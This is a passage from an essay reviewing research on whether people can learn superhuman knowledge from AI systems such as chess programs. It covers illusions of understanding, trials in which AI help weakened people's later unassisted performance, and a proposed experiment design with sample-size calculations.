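A single real success can also spread. Brinkmann and colleagues simulated groups in which machines introduced strategies that people rarely find. The strategies lasted when each generation copied the previous generation's best performer, but not when it copied someone at random.

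Failures to teach people would be much stronger evidence if somebody proved that no rule small enough for a person to use gives the right answers. No program can find the shortest description of everything, because some programs run forever. But a rule for people must also be quick to use, so the search can be limited to programs that finish quickly. In principle, a computer could try every short program, stop each one after a fixed number of steps, and check its answers against an endgame database.

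Forty bits is roughly the information in "check whether the knight can reach f5". There are about two trillion programs of that length or shorter, and a computer might be able to check them all. At 1,000 bits, about a paragraph of English, there are more than 10³⁰⁰ programs, far too many to search. A proof that no short rule exists would also hold only for the vocabulary of the programming language used, since one new concept can make a long rule short.

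### The feeling of having understood

It would be cheaper to ask pupils whether they understand a machine's idea than to test them, but people judge their own understanding badly. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
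2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain, by about half a standard deviation in two of the studies. They overestimated their understanding less for facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta. The fall in ratings may be partly a general loss of confidence, because Meyers and colleagues found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023) that explaining something unrelated also exposes the illusion of understanding.

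Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI tools could lead scientists to "produce more but understand less". People easily mistake other people's understanding for their own. In one experiment they cite, participants who heard that scientists understood a phenomenon well said they understood it better themselves, though they had learned nothing about it. In another, students overestimated their knowledge after answering test questions with an AI system's help. Messeri and Crockett also think scientists may treat an accurate predictive model as an explanation, although it may work nothing like the process that produced the data. A chess player with a program running could also overestimate their own understanding, because every position seems clear while the program is evaluating it.

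Some research on AI explanations measures only how well people feel they understand. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that text written by language models raised people's perceived understanding of charts about AI systems by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26 points. But according to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues found that people who felt they understood a system after reading explanations were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

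*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that players' ratings of their own success in a board-game experiment correlated with their scores at 0.41. Self-ratings are therefore somewhat informative, but they account for only about 17% of the variation in scores, which is far too little to replace a test.

### What each explanation predicts

There are four main explanations of why people haven't learned what a machine knows, and they predict different results:

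- If nobody has taught the knowledge well yet, pupils' scores on new cases keep rising with more hours of teaching, and better lessons speed this up.
- If the knowledge is tacit, pupils who study examples improve, while those who only read explanations do no better than those who practise alone.
- If the knowledge is too large, pupils' scores rise and then level off, while a learner with a bigger or faster memory keeps improving on the same lessons.
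- If the machine's advantage is computation, teaching helps little, but people catch up when they can examine as many positions as the machine does.

A short trial can't distinguish knowledge that is too large for people to learn from knowledge they haven't had time to learn, because a pupil's progress could take a long time to level off. Suppose she learns six patterns an hour and each hour forgets one in every thousand she knows. She can never know more than 6,000, because by then she forgets as fast as she learns. If the skill requires 50,000 patterns, she will stay far behind the machine. But after 100 hours she knows about 570 patterns, compared with 600 if she forgot nothing, and hardly any test could detect the difference. She needs about 3,000 hours to reach 95% of her limit.

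The test for tacit knowledge can also give the wrong answer, since an explanation may fail only because it was badly written. A better test would be to have pupils who learned from examples write instructions for new pupils. If the new pupils learn from the instructions alone, the knowledge can be put into words. Brinkmann and colleagues collected written strategies from their participants but did not pass them on to the next generation, so their experiment doesn't show whether the words alone would have been enough.

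Computation is the easiest of the four to test. If a chess program is limited to 400 positions per move, a player with a board and a notebook could examine as many in a little over an hour, at ten seconds each. If the program still chooses better moves, its advantage comes from judgement. Without such a limit, a person could not match the program's search. At the same pace, a person would need a year and a half without sleep to examine as many positions as AlphaZero did in one minute against Stockfish.

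### What recent trials have measured

Several 2026 trials tested people after taking the AI system away, and they show why scores achieved with help are a poor measure of learning. In the board-game experiment, players with an AI assistant finished with an average of 27.3 of 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for players without one. When everyone then played alone, those who had used the assistant averaged only 0.25 discs more, with a margin of error from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more.

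In *AIfred* (2026), participants who used ChatGPT scored 7.3 out of 10 on a maths problem with its help and 4.4 on a second problem alone. Those who used a tutoring robot scored 6.7 with its help and 7.0 alone. In an experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 349 people could ask GPT-5 for help with 11 fraction problems, then had to solve three more alone. Another 318 worked on all 14 without help. The help left people worse at solving problems alone.

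These trials concern skills that people already know how to teach, so they are evidence about teaching methods, not superhuman knowledge. They show that giving people access to a capable system is different from teaching them. An experiment in which people only use a superhuman program and then fail without it would therefore give little evidence about whether they could learn from it.

Earlier studies are even less informative. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed 74 studies of people making decisions with AI advice. The typical study had one session and no practice, and the median number of trials was 30. Only ten studies told participants the correct answers in any condition, and none compared people who got this feedback with people who didn't.

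Explanations seemed to help only when people also got feedback on the right answers. With explanations alone, the human and the AI system together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the uncertainty range for that estimate includes no benefit. Berger and colleagues warn that these are comparisons between different studies, so something else may explain the pattern. The comparisons also measure joint performance, which can improve without the person learning anything about the task.

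Other researchers have proposed stricter standards. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes a test of whether people who check claims with an AI system become better at checking claims alone. After a delay, they check new claims, and their results are compared with those of people who spent the time practising without AI. Both groups have the same other resources, such as web search. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of randomised experiments, included only those that tested students without AI, had a control group without AI and involved at least 50 people. It excluded comparisons with human tutoring, so it can't show whether AI teaches better than a person.

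The most useful idea for a chess trial is the placebo explanation used in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). Learners practised two common tactics, forks and pins, with the best moves shown to them. Some got no explanation, some got a useful one, and some got a placebo that looked like an explanation but taught nothing, and then everyone took a test. A placebo group shows how much of the improvement comes merely from having something to read.

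Another trial, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), comes closer to tacit knowledge. Language models turned the unstated know-how of experienced tutors into written guidelines, and novice tutors were randomly assigned different versions to read before replying to students' mistakes. The researchers judged how useful and caring the replies were. The same method could compare ways of wording a machine's know-how, if the novices also had to work without the guidelines.

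### One trial for all four explanations

Chess is a poor choice for such a trial. Club players might only pick up ordinary chess that a human coach could have taught them, and there are too few grandmasters to fill several groups. Researchers could instead invent a board game, so that every pupil starts without experience. They could train a program on it by self-play and save three versions of increasing strength to use as teachers. Then they would:

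1. Divide the pupils at random. Some study a teacher's lines of play, some read explanations of its moves, and some do both.
2. Give a comparison group the same positions for the same number of hours, with feedback on each move and placebo explanations.
3. Test everyone after 10, 30, 100 and 300 hours, and again a month later, on positions they have never seen and without help.
4. Score each move by letting the strongest program play the position out for both sides, so that a good move counts even if the teacher would have chosen another.

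Comparing the different types of lesson would test for tacit knowledge, and the repeated tests would show whether learning levels off. To test whether computation is the obstacle, the final exam could include some positions where students have an hour to think and play against a program limited to searching 400 positions. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends preregistration, which means publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. Here it would stop researchers from deciding afterwards which explanation a disappointing result supports.

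Comparing the three teachers' pupils would show whether pupils learn less as the gap between teacher and pupil grows. Researchers would have to compare how many points the pupils gain, not the share of the gap they close, because the same gain closes a smaller share of a larger gap. A pupil who gains 100 rating points closes a quarter of the gap with a teacher 400 points ahead, but only a twelfth with a teacher 1,200 points ahead.

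Even a real fall in the gains might come from a poor match between teacher and pupils. When engineers train a small network to copy a larger one, a process called distillation, the largest teacher doesn't always produce the best student. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the best size for the teacher depends on the size of the student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) confirmed that there is a best size, but found that the amount of training the teacher has had also matters. Human pupils may similarly learn more from a series of increasingly strong teachers than from starting with the strongest. The trial should include a group taught this way, so that a poor match isn't mistaken for a limit in the pupils.

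### How many people would it take?

Suppose that without teaching people get 25% of the test positions right, and the lesson raises this to 45%, which is roughly how much the grandmasters improved. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, called 80% power, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of independent answers needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

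where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here this is 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.2475) / 0.04, or about 85. With the 52 answers the four grandmasters gave in each phase, two separate groups would have only about a 59% chance of showing the difference.

Answers from the same person aren't independent, because a talented player does well on most of them. If each person answers 20 puzzles and the correlation between a person's answers is 0.1, researchers need 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many answers, or about 247 per group, which takes 13 people. A few unusually easy puzzles can also distort the results, so the analysis has to treat both the people and the puzzles as samples.

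The comparison group is a bigger problem, because practice also helps. If practice alone takes people from 25% to 35%, the lesson adds only ten points, and the formula gives about 370 independent answers per group, which requires 54 people. Three types of lesson from three teachers, plus the comparison group, make ten groups. At 300 hours per person, 540 people would study for 162,000 hours, or about 80 years of full-time work.

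Researchers could start with just two groups, because a success would settle more than a failure. One group would get the best available lessons, with both examples and explanations, and the other would only practise. If the taught group eventually played as well as the machine, researchers wouldn't need the other eight groups for that game. If it didn't, those groups would help them find out why.

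Showing that pupils have stopped improving takes even more evidence. If they score about 45% on two consecutive tests, each test needs roughly 760 independent answers to rule out a real gain of five points between them. Three hundred hours would also be too short for the pupil who forgets one pattern in a thousand, because she would be only about a quarter of the way to her limit.

### Networks as stand-in pupils

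Researchers could give neural networks much longer courses than they could give people, at far lower cost. They could also make a network bigger and change nothing else, which they can't do with a person. If a small network levels off and a larger one keeps improving on the same lessons, the limit is the small network's size, not the teaching. Researchers could also restrict a network to holding about four items at once, to see which lessons it can still learn under a limit like that of human working memory. Schut and colleagues already used networks as pupils to select the ideas they taught to grandmasters.

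But networks don't learn as people do. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) compares how people and AI models use what they learned about cause and effect in one puzzle to solve another. People with the earlier experience needed 13.9 attempts on average, compared with 20.7 for people without it. The experience helped them even with their first solution, which took 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0. The AI models that benefited from earlier experience did so only after finding a first solution on their own. A network might therefore fail to benefit from a lesson that a person would use immediately.

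A small network might easily learn to recognise a patient's race from X-ray textures that people can't see, so its success wouldn't show that radiologists could learn to do it. To use a network as a stand-in for human learners, researchers would first have to find one that reproduces human results on lessons people have already taken, then check whether it predicts how people do on new ones.

Messeri and Crockett warn that AI "Surrogates" proposed as replacements for human participants can seem to represent everyone while reflecting the views in their training data. An AI used in place of a human pupil has a similar weakness. Even if it predicts the average person's score well, it may miss the rare person who learns what others can't, and one such person is enough to refute the claim that the knowledge can't be transmitted to humans.
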